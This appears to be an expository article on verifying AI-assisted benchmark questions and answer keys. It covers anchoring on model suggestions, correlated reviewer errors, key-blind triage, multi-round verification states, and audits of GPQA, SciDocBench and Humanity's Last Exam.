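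The suggestions didn't save time. In the New York experiment, annotators took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without help, 66 seconds with highlighted suggestions from GPT-4 and about 78 seconds with listed ones. The assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may account for the extra time, so the figures don't establish that suggestions slow people down. Assisted annotators felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they did no better or worse than the unaided group on questions that tested their basic understanding.

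When annotators worked unaided, the majority chose only 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. When they saw GPT-4's choices, the majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on the display. The share that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and it was highest when the themes were already highlighted. One theme, basing decisions on data, went from 4 excerpts to 19, so a researcher using the assisted labels would have reported it as a common reason for getting vaccinated instead of a rare one.

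Schroeder and colleagues then used each set of human labels to grade the models. They measured performance with *F1*, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are right, with recall, the share of the right labels that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when scored against the unaided labels and 0.79 when scored against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's average rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79. Neither model's own labels changed between the two comparisons. The largest increase for a single theme was 0.56, for GPT-4 on "Health Education & Support" (from 0.20 to 0.76).

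Suppose a model applies a theme to 20 excerpts and unaided people also apply it to 20, but only 8 excerpts are in both sets. Precision and recall are both 8/20, so the model's F1 is 0.40. Now a new group sees the model's list, accepts 17 of its 20 choices and adds 3 of its own. Measured against this group's choices, the model's precision and recall are both 17/20, so its F1 is 0.85. The score is 0.45 higher because the reference answers are now closer to the model's.

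The experiment can't rule out that the suggestions were good. With subjective labels, an unaided majority isn't necessarily right, and the suggestions may have helped some annotators notice themes they would otherwise have missed. But *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) found a similar effect in grammatical analysis, where fixed conventions leave less room for opinion. When people corrected a program's analysis of sentences, their annotations were worse than those made without it, and the program appeared more accurate than it was.

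Even if the suggestions were good, the comparison between models would be unfair because only one model helped set the standard. Answer keys can have the same problem, since each mistaken key that reviewers approve can add to the self-bias of the model that drafted it.

### When two reviewers agree

Projects often have two people review each item and report how often they agree. Agreement is good evidence that an answer is correct if the reviewers worked independently, since they are unlikely to reach the same wrong answer by chance. If both saw the same AI suggestion, they may agree because it influenced them both.

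Suppose that 10 of 100 items have wrong keys, and that two reviewers see the keys. Each accepts all 90 correct keys and misses half of the wrong ones. If their misses are unrelated, then on average they both miss 2.5 wrong keys, both catch 2.5 and disagree about the other 5, so they agree on 95% of the items. If the same five wrong keys look plausible to both reviewers, they agree on every item, but they both accept 5 wrong keys instead of 2.5.

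In the second case, the reviewers never disagree, so nothing prompts anyone to recheck the five wrong keys. Correcting the agreement figure for chance doesn't solve this, because the correction accounts for lucky matches but not for reviewers being influenced by the same key. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's mistakes were more systematic when they corrected a machine's labels than when they worked without them. Adding a third reviewer who sees the same key may therefore help much less than expected.

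### Experts and whole questions

Beck's and Schroeder's teams both used crowdworkers, and neither asked anyone to judge a complete question with its options and key, so the size of the effects they found may not carry over to question review. Reviewing a question does involve both kinds of task they studied. Whether the key is right is usually a matter of fact, like an emissions figure, while deciding whether the question tests the intended ability takes interpretation, as choosing themes does. Experts ought to do much better than crowdworkers on errors that take knowledge to spot, but studies from other fields suggest that a wrong AI suggestion can still mislead them.

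In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to mark a student's exercise that came with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could work out that the exercise deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Some teachers read that the suggested mark came from a colleague, and others that it came from an AI. When the suggestion was too low, teachers' marks were off by an average of 1.38 points if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.58 if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the suggestion was too high, the source made no detectable difference.

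Every teacher saw a suggested mark, so the study measures only what the AI label adds to the suggestion's influence. It does show that professional experience isn't enough to remove the label's influence, even when the evidence against the suggestion is on the same page.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a more dramatic result from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 19.8% and 79.7%. Part of each gap may be because correct suggestions helped, and a real product might be wrong less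 often than this simulated AI.

Suggestions can also improve people's work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions and incorrect advice made decisions worse than no advice did. Whether advice helps on average therefore depends on how often the model is right. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians in one randomised trial reasoned no better with GPT-4 than with conventional resources, while those in a later randomised trial improved modestly with GPT-4.

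Assistance can also save scarce expert time. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) describes a project in which a language model proposed emissions figures from company reports and non-experts judged them, which substantially reduced the need for specialists. This is a sensible way to produce data in bulk, but a test must meet a stricter standard, because the errors that survive are likely to be ones the model itself makes. A method can therefore produce more accurate answers on average and still be a poor way to check that model's answer keys.

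Experts don't always follow an AI's suggestions. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers compared notes by physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment with notes by physicians who had not. The researchers could barely tell the two apart, which is evidence that the physicians didn't copy the assessments wholesale. Those physicians also met the patients and could form their own view, much as a question reviewer does by solving an item before looking at the answer key.

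Knowing that a machine wrote something can also make people judge it more harshly. In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, students rated questions as slightly less relevant and less well worded when a label attributed them to ChatGPT, regardless of who wrote them. The students were judging questions for their own study rather than checking answer keys, and they rated all of the questions highly. Still, the result is a reason to hide an item's author as well as its answer from reviewers. Earlier verdicts also need to be hidden when the reviewer is a language model, since *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that seven of eight models shifted their scores when they saw a previous score.

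## How blind triage works

A blind review may hide an item's author, its answer key, a model's assessment of it, or other reviewers' decisions, but it doesn't have to hide them all. Each can lead to a different mistake if reviewers see it.

### Four things to hide

When reviewers know an item's source, they may judge the author instead of the question. The students who gave lower ratings to questions with a ChatGPT label did this, and a reviewer might also be lenient towards a respected colleague. Hiding the source prevents both biases, but reviewers may still prefer the smooth wording that models often produce.

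Hiding the *answer key* guards against wrong keys, because the reviewer has to solve the question. It also helps expose a second defensible answer, since a reviewer who must choose between the options is more likely to notice that two of them fit. If the question came from a document, the project should hide the document too, because a reviewer who has just read it may not notice that the question makes no sense without it.

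A model's suggestion or confidence can influence a reviewer even when it doesn't reveal the answer key. If the review form shows that a model is 95% confident in one item and 60% in another, most people will study the second and skim the first, so they will tend to miss the same errors the model missed.

Hiding other reviewers' verdicts guards against false agreement. If the second reviewer can see that the first wrote "accept", a matching verdict adds little evidence.

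None of these protections replaces the others, so a dataset's documentation should state what reviewers could see at each stage, not just that the review was blind.

### From mixed pool to final verdict

A full procedure has eight steps:

1. Put human-written and machine-written candidates into one pool. If every item comes from a model, reviewers know the source before they start.
2. Give all items the same format, with uniform punctuation and no labels or file names that reveal their origin.
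3. Shuffle the items, and shuffle the options within each item unless they have a natural order, such as dates.
4. Assign each item to two reviewers who had no part in writing or editing it.
5. Have each reviewer answer the question alone, then record the answer, a verdict and a reason. The software locks this record.
6. Show the reviewer the key, the explanation and any source passage, and ask whether the evidence supports the key and rules out the other options.
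7. Record the second verdict beside the first, with the reason for any change.
8. Send the item to a third person if the two first answers differ, if either differs from the key, or if the final verdicts differ. The third person also answers the question before reading about the dispute.

*ZenGen* (2026) describes a similar procedure for SoMBench, a test of social reasoning that asks, for example, what one character believes about another. Fifteen students with backgrounds in psychology checked 3,484 candidate questions, with two independent reviewers for each. The reviewers answered each question without seeing the reference answer, then checked that answer and the reasoning behind it. A third reviewer settled disagreements. Reviewers passed 3,034 candidates (87%) unchanged and discarded three irreparable ones. The team corrected the other 447 and had them rechecked.

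To see why the procedure requires so many records, suppose a model reads a news article from February 2023 and drafts the question "Which planet has the most known moons?" The options are Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune, and the keyed answer is Jupiter. The article was correct when it was published because astronomers had just raised Jupiter's count to 92, ahead of Saturn's 83.

One reviewer answers Saturn and the other answers Jupiter, but both mark the item "accept". A form that recorded only verdicts would show agreement, although the reviewers disagree about the answer.

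The software now reveals the key and the article. The reviewer who chose Saturn reads the article, assumes they misremembered, and switches to Jupiter. Both reviewers now support the key, so a project that kept only final answers would record a unanimous but mistaken result. Because the first answers differed, the item goes to a third person, who looks up the current figures. Astronomers raised Saturn's count to 145 in May 2023, and it reached 274 in 2025. The third person changes the key to Saturn and rewrites the question as "In 2025, which planet had the most known moons?" Because the item has changed, two new reviewers start from the beginning.

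The record of changed answers can show that a reviewer often gives up a correct answer after seeing the key. The project should then put more weight on that reviewer's first answers.

### Judging the wording before the content

Revealing information in stages also helps reviewers judge a question's wording. They should judge it first, because someone who already knows what a question is about can understand it even when the wording is poor.

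Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) used this order for a Korean benchmark in *KLEAR*. They had GPT-5.5 turn existing exam questions into harder ones that require the same knowledge but make the test-taker work out how it applies. For each original question, the model listed the facts and rules behind it. For example, if the original depended on a rule that protects bank deposits up to a limit at each institution, a new question could use that rule but no rule outside the list.

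Of 1,964 candidate questions, 623 passed automated checks, and professional annotators reviewed 301 of those. The annotators first saw each question with its options and key. They judged whether it read naturally, whether the situation was realistic, and whether the length, grammar or format of the options gave the answer away. After recording these verdicts, they saw the list of facts and rules and judged whether it supported the key and whether the question required the intended kind of reasoning.

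The annotators passed 252 of the 301 candidates. The most common fault was awkward or unclear wording, found in 7% of candidates, while the listed knowledge failed to support the key in only 2%. GPT-5.5 revised the 49 failures using the annotators' comments, and the annotators judged them again in the same two stages. They passed 35. The team discarded the other 14, eight of which failed a criterion they had met before the revision.

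The number of annotators may have affected how many revised questions passed. In the first batch, where two people judged each candidate and either could fail it, 23 of 37 revised questions passed. In the second batch, where one person judged each candidate, all 12 passed. The numbers are small and the batches may have differed in other ways, but a project that saves effort by using one reviewer for revised questions risks accepting flawed ones.

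The KLEAR procedure is a good model for the order in which to ask questions, but it doesn't include key-blind solving. The annotators saw the key from the start and were instructed not to check it against their own knowledge in the first stage. In the second stage, they compared it with a list written by GPT-5.5. If that list misstated a rule, a wrong key could match it.

### Mixing the pool and excluding authors

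Kell, Roberts and colleagues (2024) built *RealMedQA* to pair questions that doctors might ask in practice with recommendations from British clinical guidelines as the answers. Six medical students and junior doctors wrote 1,150 question-answer pairs, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote about 100,000. Four of the six then checked 800 human pairs and 400 machine pairs. They saw the answers but not whether a person or the model had written each pair, and nobody checked their own. They rated whether a doctor would plausibly ask the question and whether the guideline answered it.

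A pair counted as "ideal" if it got the top rating on both criteria, as 22.2% of the human pairs and 13.0% of the machine pairs did. The verifiers didn't see source labels, so an AI label could not have lowered their ratings. Each ideal pair still cost less with the model, about $9 compared with $17 for the human ones, and nearly all of the $9 paid for checking. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, so its yield is weak evidence of what a current one would achieve.

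The blinded verifiers still disagreed on some judgments. Kell and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. On whether a question was completely plausible, kappa was 0.85 for human-written questions and 0.59 for model-written ones. On whether the guideline completely answered the question, it was only 0.37 and 0.22, respectively. When reviewers disagree this much, the project probably needs a clearer definition of "answered". A pilot round can reveal such problems with little effort, and Kell and colleagues had used one to revise their instructions.

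Excluding authors matters for repaired questions as well as new ones. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026) reviews a study by Iembo and colleagues that compared 36 questions with their revised versions. Ten outside evaluators found no significant overall difference between the versions, but four of the study's own authors preferred the revisions. These four had also calibrated their ratings beforehand, which may partly explain the different result. Moore and Diana recommend keeping both versions and having people who don't know which is which check whether the revision removed the fault without adding another.

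### Whether reviewers can tell who wrote an item

Removing the author's name does little good if the text reveals who wrote it. Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, tested this with undergraduate problems in game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. They collected problems from courses at five American universities and had GPT-5 write others. Gemini 3.0 Pro rewrote all of them in a single style and supplied the solutions. Then 67 people who had studied game theory, about half of them economics doctoral students, each sorted 40 problems into human-written and machine-written, earning 50 cents for every correct answer.

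The evaluators correctly identified whether a problem was written by a human or a machine 50.9% of the time, about the same as chance. The doctoral students did no better than the undergraduates. Evaluators mistook machine-written problems for human-written ones more than half the time.

The two sets of problems did differ, however. Golub and colleagues pooled all 2,680 guesses and compared them with randomly shuffled labels, and fewer than 2% of the shuffles matched the guesses as well as the true labels did. The difference showed only when evaluators could see solutions. In those conditions, their medium- or high-confidence guesses were right 53.4% of the time.

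A simple statistical classifier based on nine features, such as word counts, did much better, at 67% to 70%. Its most consistent clue was the ratio of solution words to question words, which averaged 2.27 for human problems and 1.66 or 1.96 for GPT-5's, depending on the prompt.

These results suggest that hiding the source can work for an individual reviewer. But every problem had been rewritten in the same way, so the results may not hold for unedited text. A project that standardises its questions this thoroughly should do so before anyone solves them, because rewriting can change a question's meaning. It should also hold back worked solutions until reviewers have recorded a first verdict.

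If experts can't recognise machine-written questions, the project can't rely on them to catch contributors who pass off a model's work as their own. It therefore has to record each question's origin when the question is submitted.

Reviewers who judge one item at a time also won't notice a difference that exists only between whole sets. A problem with a short solution isn't defective, but a dataset full of them may test less reasoning than its makers intended. After triage, someone should look up whether each accepted item came from a human or a machine, then compare the two groups.

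### The case for telling reviewers

Some people would rather tell reviewers that a model wrote an item, because models make characteristic mistakes and a reviewer who expects them may find them faster. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) provides an example that supports this view. Bayram took 12,000 five-option Turkish questions and had a model add five more options to each, chosen from other questions in the same subject. This is risky for negative questions. If a question asks which animal is not a mammal, any added option that isn't a mammal is also a right answer.

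GPT-6 Astra answered 981 of the questions in both forms. With ten options, its accuracy fell by 24.4 percentage points on questions that a keyword rule classed as negative, and by 5.9 points on the others. A reviewer who knew how the options were added would know to check the negative questions first.

However, that reviewer needs to know which type of error to look for, not who or what wrote the item. A project can give all reviewers the same checklist for human and machine items, including "on negative questions, test every option". Reviewers then don't have to rely on their own ideas of what machine-written questions look like. Golub and colleagues' evaluators most often mistook machine problems for human ones, while the classifier more often did the opposite, so the evaluators were probably using different and less useful clues.

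The project can still reveal an item's source after the first verdict and let the reviewer look again. This keeps any benefit of knowing the source and lets the project measure it. Suppose reviewers then reject another 40 machine-written items, and someone who doesn't know the source checks those 40. If that person finds real faults in 30 of them, the disclosure helped, but if only five have faults, it mainly made the reviewers harsher.

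### How blinding fails

An option's style can reveal its source even after the label is removed. The options that Bayram borrowed averaged 18 characters, and the original ones averaged 24. In pairs from the same question, the original option was longer than the borrowed one about 59% of the time, counting ties as half. This is a weak clue in any one comparison, but a reviewer who sees hundreds of ten-option questions may start to notice it.

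Metadata can be more revealing. Item numbers may run in order of authorship, a spreadsheet may have a hidden column for the author, or text copied from a chatbot may keep its formatting marks. A web form may hide the key on the screen but leave it in the page's code. The project can test for leaks by asking reviewers at the end to guess each item's source. It should pool the guesses, since Golub and colleagues found a signal in the pooled data that no individual's score showed.

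The audit of Turkish MMLU Pro shows that a well-designed form can guarantee little. Bayram recruited two unpaid volunteers, both native Turkish speakers with university degrees, to check 200 questions. The instructions asked them to list every defensible answer before they saw the keys or learned which options were borrowed. They were then to judge the key and each borrowed option in a second pass, once they had this information.

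The returned files included a script for querying a language model, and Bayram could not establish whether anyone had run it. Another script had clearly produced one reviewer's second pass, because it reproduced the second-pass files byte for byte when Bayram ran it on that reviewer's first-pass answers and the revealed keys. In those files, all 1,000 borrowed options were rated as valid and plausible distractors, including some that the same reviewer had earlier marked as correct answers.

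The first pass may not have been fully blind either, because, according to the correction log, a reviewer deferred to the key on one question. The corrections also used one reviewer's answers to settle the other's, so the final records aren't independent. One set lists 47 questions with more than one right answer, while the other lists 31 and leaves 25 unresolved. Both support the concern that borrowing creates second right answers, but neither gives a reliable rate. Bayram discloses all of this and describes the records as "human-checked but unverified".

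Better software would have prevented some of these problems. It could have stored the reviewer's first answer and the time before sending the key to the reviewer's computer. It could also have flagged a column with the same entry in every row, or an option that one person had marked both right and wrong.

### Reviewers who secretly use a model

Software can't easily prevent a reviewer from pasting the question into a chatbot in another window. The reviewer never saw the key, so the answer looks blind, but it may repeat the mistake of the model that wrote the item. In the earlier example with 50 wrong keys among 1,000 items, a reviewer who worked alone caught 45. If the reviewer instead asks the model that wrote the questions, and it repeats 30 of its 50 mistakes, the check will catch only 20. The reviewer will also agree with the key more often, which will make the dataset look better.

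Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave 250 online participants a survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and recorded their typing, copying and pasting. They suspected AI help from under 10% of participants recruited through Prolific and over 80% of those recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, but could not confirm who had used a model.

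*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) draws on a survey of 2,500 Prolific workers and linked records of 712,930 submissions. Few submissions involved AI, and a small group of workers made most of those that did. Researchers routinely approved these submissions, so approval doesn't show that a person did the work.

Both studies looked at online research participants, and specialists who review questions may behave differently. But model use concentrated among a few reviewers would be a serious problem for a dataset, because review teams are usually small. If ten people share 5,000 items equally, one who relies on a model supplies 500 verdicts, so it makes sense to look for unusual patterns by reviewer as well as by item.

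Researchers often rely on writing style and speed to detect AI use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen signs of AI use, most often an AI-like style or an unusually fast response. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

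When a reviewer's answer is a single letter, it has no writing style that could show whether it came from a model. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose measuring how well workers' answers predict each other after allowing for what a model would answer. Suppose a model answers B to 100 questions and is wrong on ten of them. Two careful reviewers will tend to reject B on the same questions, while someone who copies the model will always answer B. The method doesn't need an answer key, but it needs answers from a model similar to the one the reviewer used.

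Measures to prevent AI use help to some extent. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study in which people labelled posts about well-being, the researchers prohibited AI use, blocked known AI browsing tools and flagged participants who copied the text. They acknowledge that no protocol can rule out AI use completely. Stricter barriers can also lower the quality of answers, as happened when Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk.

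Velutharambath and colleagues suggest requiring workers to disclose any AI use that a project allows. In blind triage, AI use fits most naturally after the reviewer's first answer is locked. Reviewers could then consult a model as they would any other reference, and record which model they used and whether it changed their verdict.

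## Verification in rounds

One pass of blind triage isn't enough. Reviewers still miss some errors, and the people who correct the others can introduce new ones.

Suppose the question is "How many days are there from 1 February to 1 March?" and its key is 28. Two people solve it without seeing the key. One answers 28, and the other says that it depends on whether it is a leap year. An editor adds "in 2024" and leaves the key alone. That deals with the objection, so someone who checks only the edit will probably approve it. But 2024 was a leap year, so the right answer is now 29. The first person's answer no longer supports the key, because it was given before the question changed.

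A revised item is a new item that nobody has verified yet. Each approval should apply only to one exact version of the question, options and answer key, and should lapse when any of them changes.

### Six states for an item

A project can apply this rule by giving each item one of six states.

| State | Meaning | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nobody has checked the item | Two people who had no part in writing it solve it key-blind. If both match the key and report no fault, it becomes verified. Otherwise it becomes disputed |
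| Disputed | Someone has raised a problem | A third person solves the item, then reads the objection. It becomes verified if the objection was a slip, revised if an editor can repair it, uncertain if the evidence doesn't settle the matter, and rejected if no repair would preserve what it tests |
| Revised | An editor has changed the item | Earlier approvals lapse, and two new people solve it as if it were unverified |
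| Verified | The current version has passed | It stays verified until someone edits it (revised) or reports a credible error (disputed) |
| Uncertain | Nobody available can establish whether it is sound | It stays out of the main score. New evidence or a suitable expert returns it to disputed |
| Rejected | The item is beyond repair | It leaves the dataset. A writer may reuse the idea in a new item, which starts as unverified |

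The loop then has four steps:

1. Send every unverified or revised item to two new solvers.
2. Mark each one verified or disputed.
3. Settle the disputes.
4. Go back to the first step if any item is now revised, and otherwise stop.

The February question starts as unverified, becomes disputed, and is marked revised when the editor adds the year. Two new people answer 29, which conflicts with the key, so the question becomes disputed again. The editor changes the key to 29, another pair agrees with it, and the question is verified. To avoid revising a bad item endlessly, the project can set a limit, such as three revisions, after which it must mark the item uncertain or reject it.

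Rechecking every change adds less work than it seems to. If 20% of the items in each round need revision, 1,000 items lead to 200 rechecks, then 40, then 8, or about 1,250 checks in all, 25% more than a single pass. Correcting a spelling mistake probably doesn't justify two more solvers, but someone other than the editor should decide whether an edit is harmless, because a lost minus sign or superscript can change the answer.

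The loop rechecks only items that someone changed, so an error that both solvers missed in the first round stays in a verified item. Finding it takes another pass over the verified items. Suppose that 100 items have wrong keys. Sixty are easy to spot, and reviewers catch 90% of them in each pass. The other 40 are hard, and reviewers catch only 10%. The first pass leaves 42 wrong keys, the second leaves 33 and the third leaves 29. If all 100 were equally easy to spot, and each pass caught 58% as the first one did here, only about 7 would remain after three. Repeating a check with similar reviewers soon stops being worthwhile, and a specialist or a different method will usually find more. Deciding when few enough errors remain takes a statistical estimate, because a round that finds few errors may only mean that the reviewers can't spot the rest.

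### Two experts and three outsiders

GPQA is an early example of this kind of checking. Rein and colleagues released it in 2023 as a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A specialist wrote each question. A second specialist in the same field answered it and gave feedback, the writer revised it, and another specialist answered the new version. Three skilled people from other fields then attempted it with web access, spending more than half an hour on average.

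The specialists' accuracy was 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised in retrospect. The outsiders' accuracy was 34%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. The gap is evidence that the questions require expertise and that a web search is a poor substitute for it. But the specialists often disagreed with the key, and the score alone can't show who was right. GPQA Diamond, a stricter subset of 198 questions, generally includes only questions where both specialists agreed with the key and most of the outsiders did not.

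Requiring specialists to agree and outsiders to fail is a good way to select hard questions. Outsiders will fail a question with a wrong answer key as well as a difficult one, but two specialists are unlikely to independently reach the same wrong answer. However, GPQA's procedure was a fixed sequence with one planned revision. In a full loop, a question that the second specialist disputed would go back for revision and then to a new reviewer.

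### Evidence that expires

Edits also invalidate earlier results on how models answer a question. In *SciDocBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models read scientific papers, an expert writes a question about a paper and records the key and an evidence locator, which is the page, table or other place that supports the key. The expert then puts the question once to each of four models, pastes in their replies unedited, and marks each as right or wrong. The question can go forward only if at least one model got it wrong. If the expert changes the question, the key or the evidence locator, the rules require all four models to answer again.

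A reviewer who didn't write the question then checks that the paper answers it, the wording is clear, the answer key is correct, and at least one model really failed. The reviewer can accept the item, return it for revision or reject it. The system also stores a digital fingerprint of the paper, so nobody can swap in another version after the models have answered.

The instructions prohibit authors from rerunning individual models selectively, because repeated attempts can get an easy question through. If each of four models answers an easy question correctly 95% of the time, the chance that at least one fails in a single set of runs is 19%. An author who could try five sets would have a 64% chance of getting the question through. Authors can still get around the prohibition, because the rule on edits allows a new set of runs after any trivial change to the wording. A project that adopts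 this rule should therefore keep the earlier replies and count how many sets each question needed.

When all four models fail a question, Wu and colleagues require independent confirmation that the evidence is sufficient and the answer is stable. This is sensible, but the reviewer sees the answer key and the models' replies from the start, so the check is less independent than having someone solve the question without seeing the key.

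### Three audits in Leipzig

*SciDocBench* checks each question as it arrives. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 research-level questions that 49 mathematicians assembled, mostly at a workshop in Leipzig in May 2026. A question qualified if at most three of five models answered it correctly. The contributor then had to write out a full solution, which in several cases exposed a mistake in the answer they had already submitted. After collecting the questions, the mathematicians also audited them in rounds, using a different method each time.

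In the first audit, every contributor could see all the questions, solutions and model answers. The discussions that followed led to corrections, some major. In the second audit, a language model checked each question for typing errors, inconsistencies, missing content and faulty reasoning. It flagged 16 possible mathematical problems. After corresponding with the organisers, the authors revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and the organisers removed three. In the third audit, authors rechecked the questions that no model had solved after several rounds of testing.

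Repeated model runs also led the authors to correct four more answers. Three of the new answers matched GPT-5.5 Pro's, and the fourth matched neither the old key nor the model's answer. This case is a good reason to treat a model's disagreement as grounds for a dispute and let a person work out the answer.

These late corrections came from people who had already written a solution and, in many cases, discussed it with colleagues. The third audit covered only questions that every model had failed, so it couldn't find a wrong answer key that a model happened to match. Correcting keys only where models fail will also tend to raise scores, because it leaves in place any points that models gained by mistake. It would be useful to audit a random sample of solved questions too.

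### Humanity's Last Exam

The problems with lighter checking are clearest in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, built HLE to be harder than existing academic tests. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote questions in over a hundred subjects. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

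In *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. A question with a short written answer passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that human review reduced these to 6,000 candidates and then to the final set.

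Human reviewers, all with graduate degrees, assessed the questions in two rounds. In the first round, one to three people scored each question and suggested improvements. In the second, organisers and the more thorough reviewers chose the best questions. The first-round instructions estimated that each question would take three to five minutes to review. Reviewers had to check whether the answer was plausible, but they could skip this check if they lacked the knowledge or if solving the question would take more than five minutes. Few graduate-level problems can be solved that quickly, so a question could enter the dataset without anyone but its author having worked out the answer.

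### How screening collects wrong keys

Screening for difficulty raises the share of faulty items, as with the question families described earlier, so a light review is especially risky. Suppose, as an illustration and not an estimate for HLE, that 50 of 1,000 candidates (5%) have wrong keys. Models match 90% of the correct keys and 5% of the wrong ones, and the project keeps only the items where the models' answers don't match the key.

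- Of the 950 items with sound keys, models miss 10%, so the project keeps 95.
- Of the 50 items with wrong keys, models miss 95%, so the project keeps 47.5 on average.

The project keeps 142.5 items, and 47.5 of them, or one third, have wrong keys. The screen has removed most of the sound items and almost none of the bad ones, without making any key worse.

The problem grows as models improve. If models match 98% of the sound keys, the project keeps only 19 sound items alongside the 47.5 bad ones, so 71% of what it keeps is wrong. A project can use its own records to calculate the most that screening could increase the share of wrong keys. Even if every item with a wrong key gets through, that share can grow by at most a factor of the number of candidates divided by the number kept. HLE's initial screen kept 13,000 of 70,000 attempts, which gives a maximum factor of about 5.4. Nobody knows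 how many of the 70,000 had wrong keys, so this factor can't be used to work out how many got through.

Rewards for difficult questions may add to the problem. A contributor who has made a mistake can pass the screen at the first attempt, while someone with a sound question may have to make it harder several times. The added complications can also introduce new errors.

One proper solving pass would remove most of the wrong keys in the illustration. Suppose an expert solves the 142.5 remaining items without seeing the keys, and the expert's answers match 80% of the sound keys and 5% of the wrong ones. About 78 items then match, and only 3% of these have wrong keys. The other 64 are disputed, and about 45 of them have wrong keys. The real gain would be smaller if experts tend to make the same mistakes as authors, but the calculation suggests that five minutes per question was too little time.

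### The audit and the makers' reply

The HLE team knew that its review had limits and invited the public to report errors after the launch. In an April 2025 notice, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reported that the team had removed every correctly reported error and questions that were easy to answer with a web search. The team replaced some of them from a backup pool and finalized the public set at 2,500 questions. The backup questions hadn't been public, so they presumably missed the scrutiny that led to their predecessors' removal, and under the rules of the loop they should have started as unverified.

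In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI research agents, published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that published evidence directly conflicted with 29% of the answers (±3.7 percentage points). *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered 321 questions and used independent experts and an AI agent that searches the literature. About half of the answers had support in the literature, and the verdict on about 20% depended on interpretation.

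One of FutureHouse's example questions is which noble gas made up the smallest share of Earth's matter in 2002, and the expected answer is oganesson. Scientists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, all in laboratories. Theory predicts that it would be a solid at ordinary temperatures, and some chemists doubt that it would behave like a noble gas. Studies of Earth's noble gases don't include it. The question is hard for a model mainly because the expected answer is doubtful.

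Phan and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper. In their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, they estimated that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when they counted every question to which at least one expert objected, a method they describe as close to FutureHouse's. For the whole public set, they estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% after two audits of 200 questions each. They used the first audit to find common faults, then removed or revised similar questions before the second.

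They also gave three reasons why a correct answer might look wrong. Reviewers sometimes missed a crucial source, such as a decades-old paper. Some questions drew on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search can't confirm. Some multiple-choice questions asked for the most plausible option rather than a perfect answer.

The first reason is persuasive, and it supports sending a lone objection to a third person before changing the key. The others are weaker. An answer that only its author can confirm may be true, but the project can't defend it, so the item should be classed as uncertain. If the correct answer is meant to be the most plausible option, the project should tell test-takers as well as reviewers. The makers' lower figures also come from a process in which question writers could argue for their own answers. This brings in evidence that reviewers lack, but it gives the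 person with most reason to defend the key another chance to do so. Even by the makers' figures, experts disputed roughly one answer in six.

### Sorting all 2,500 questions

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Alibaba then checked the whole public set. They first assessed whether each question was usable as it stood. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the explanation separately, and several models attempted each question eight times. Internal experts then decided, using the outside experts' judgments and the models' results. The team approved 668 questions (27%) without changes.

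Two independent groups of experts each proposed corrections to the questions that seemed repairable, and models suggested others. Internal experts then chose or combined the proposals, making as few edits as they could. This produced 1,143 revised questions (46%). The remaining 689 (28%) are uncertain. Each has one label for the source of the doubt and another for the kind of expert who might resolve it.

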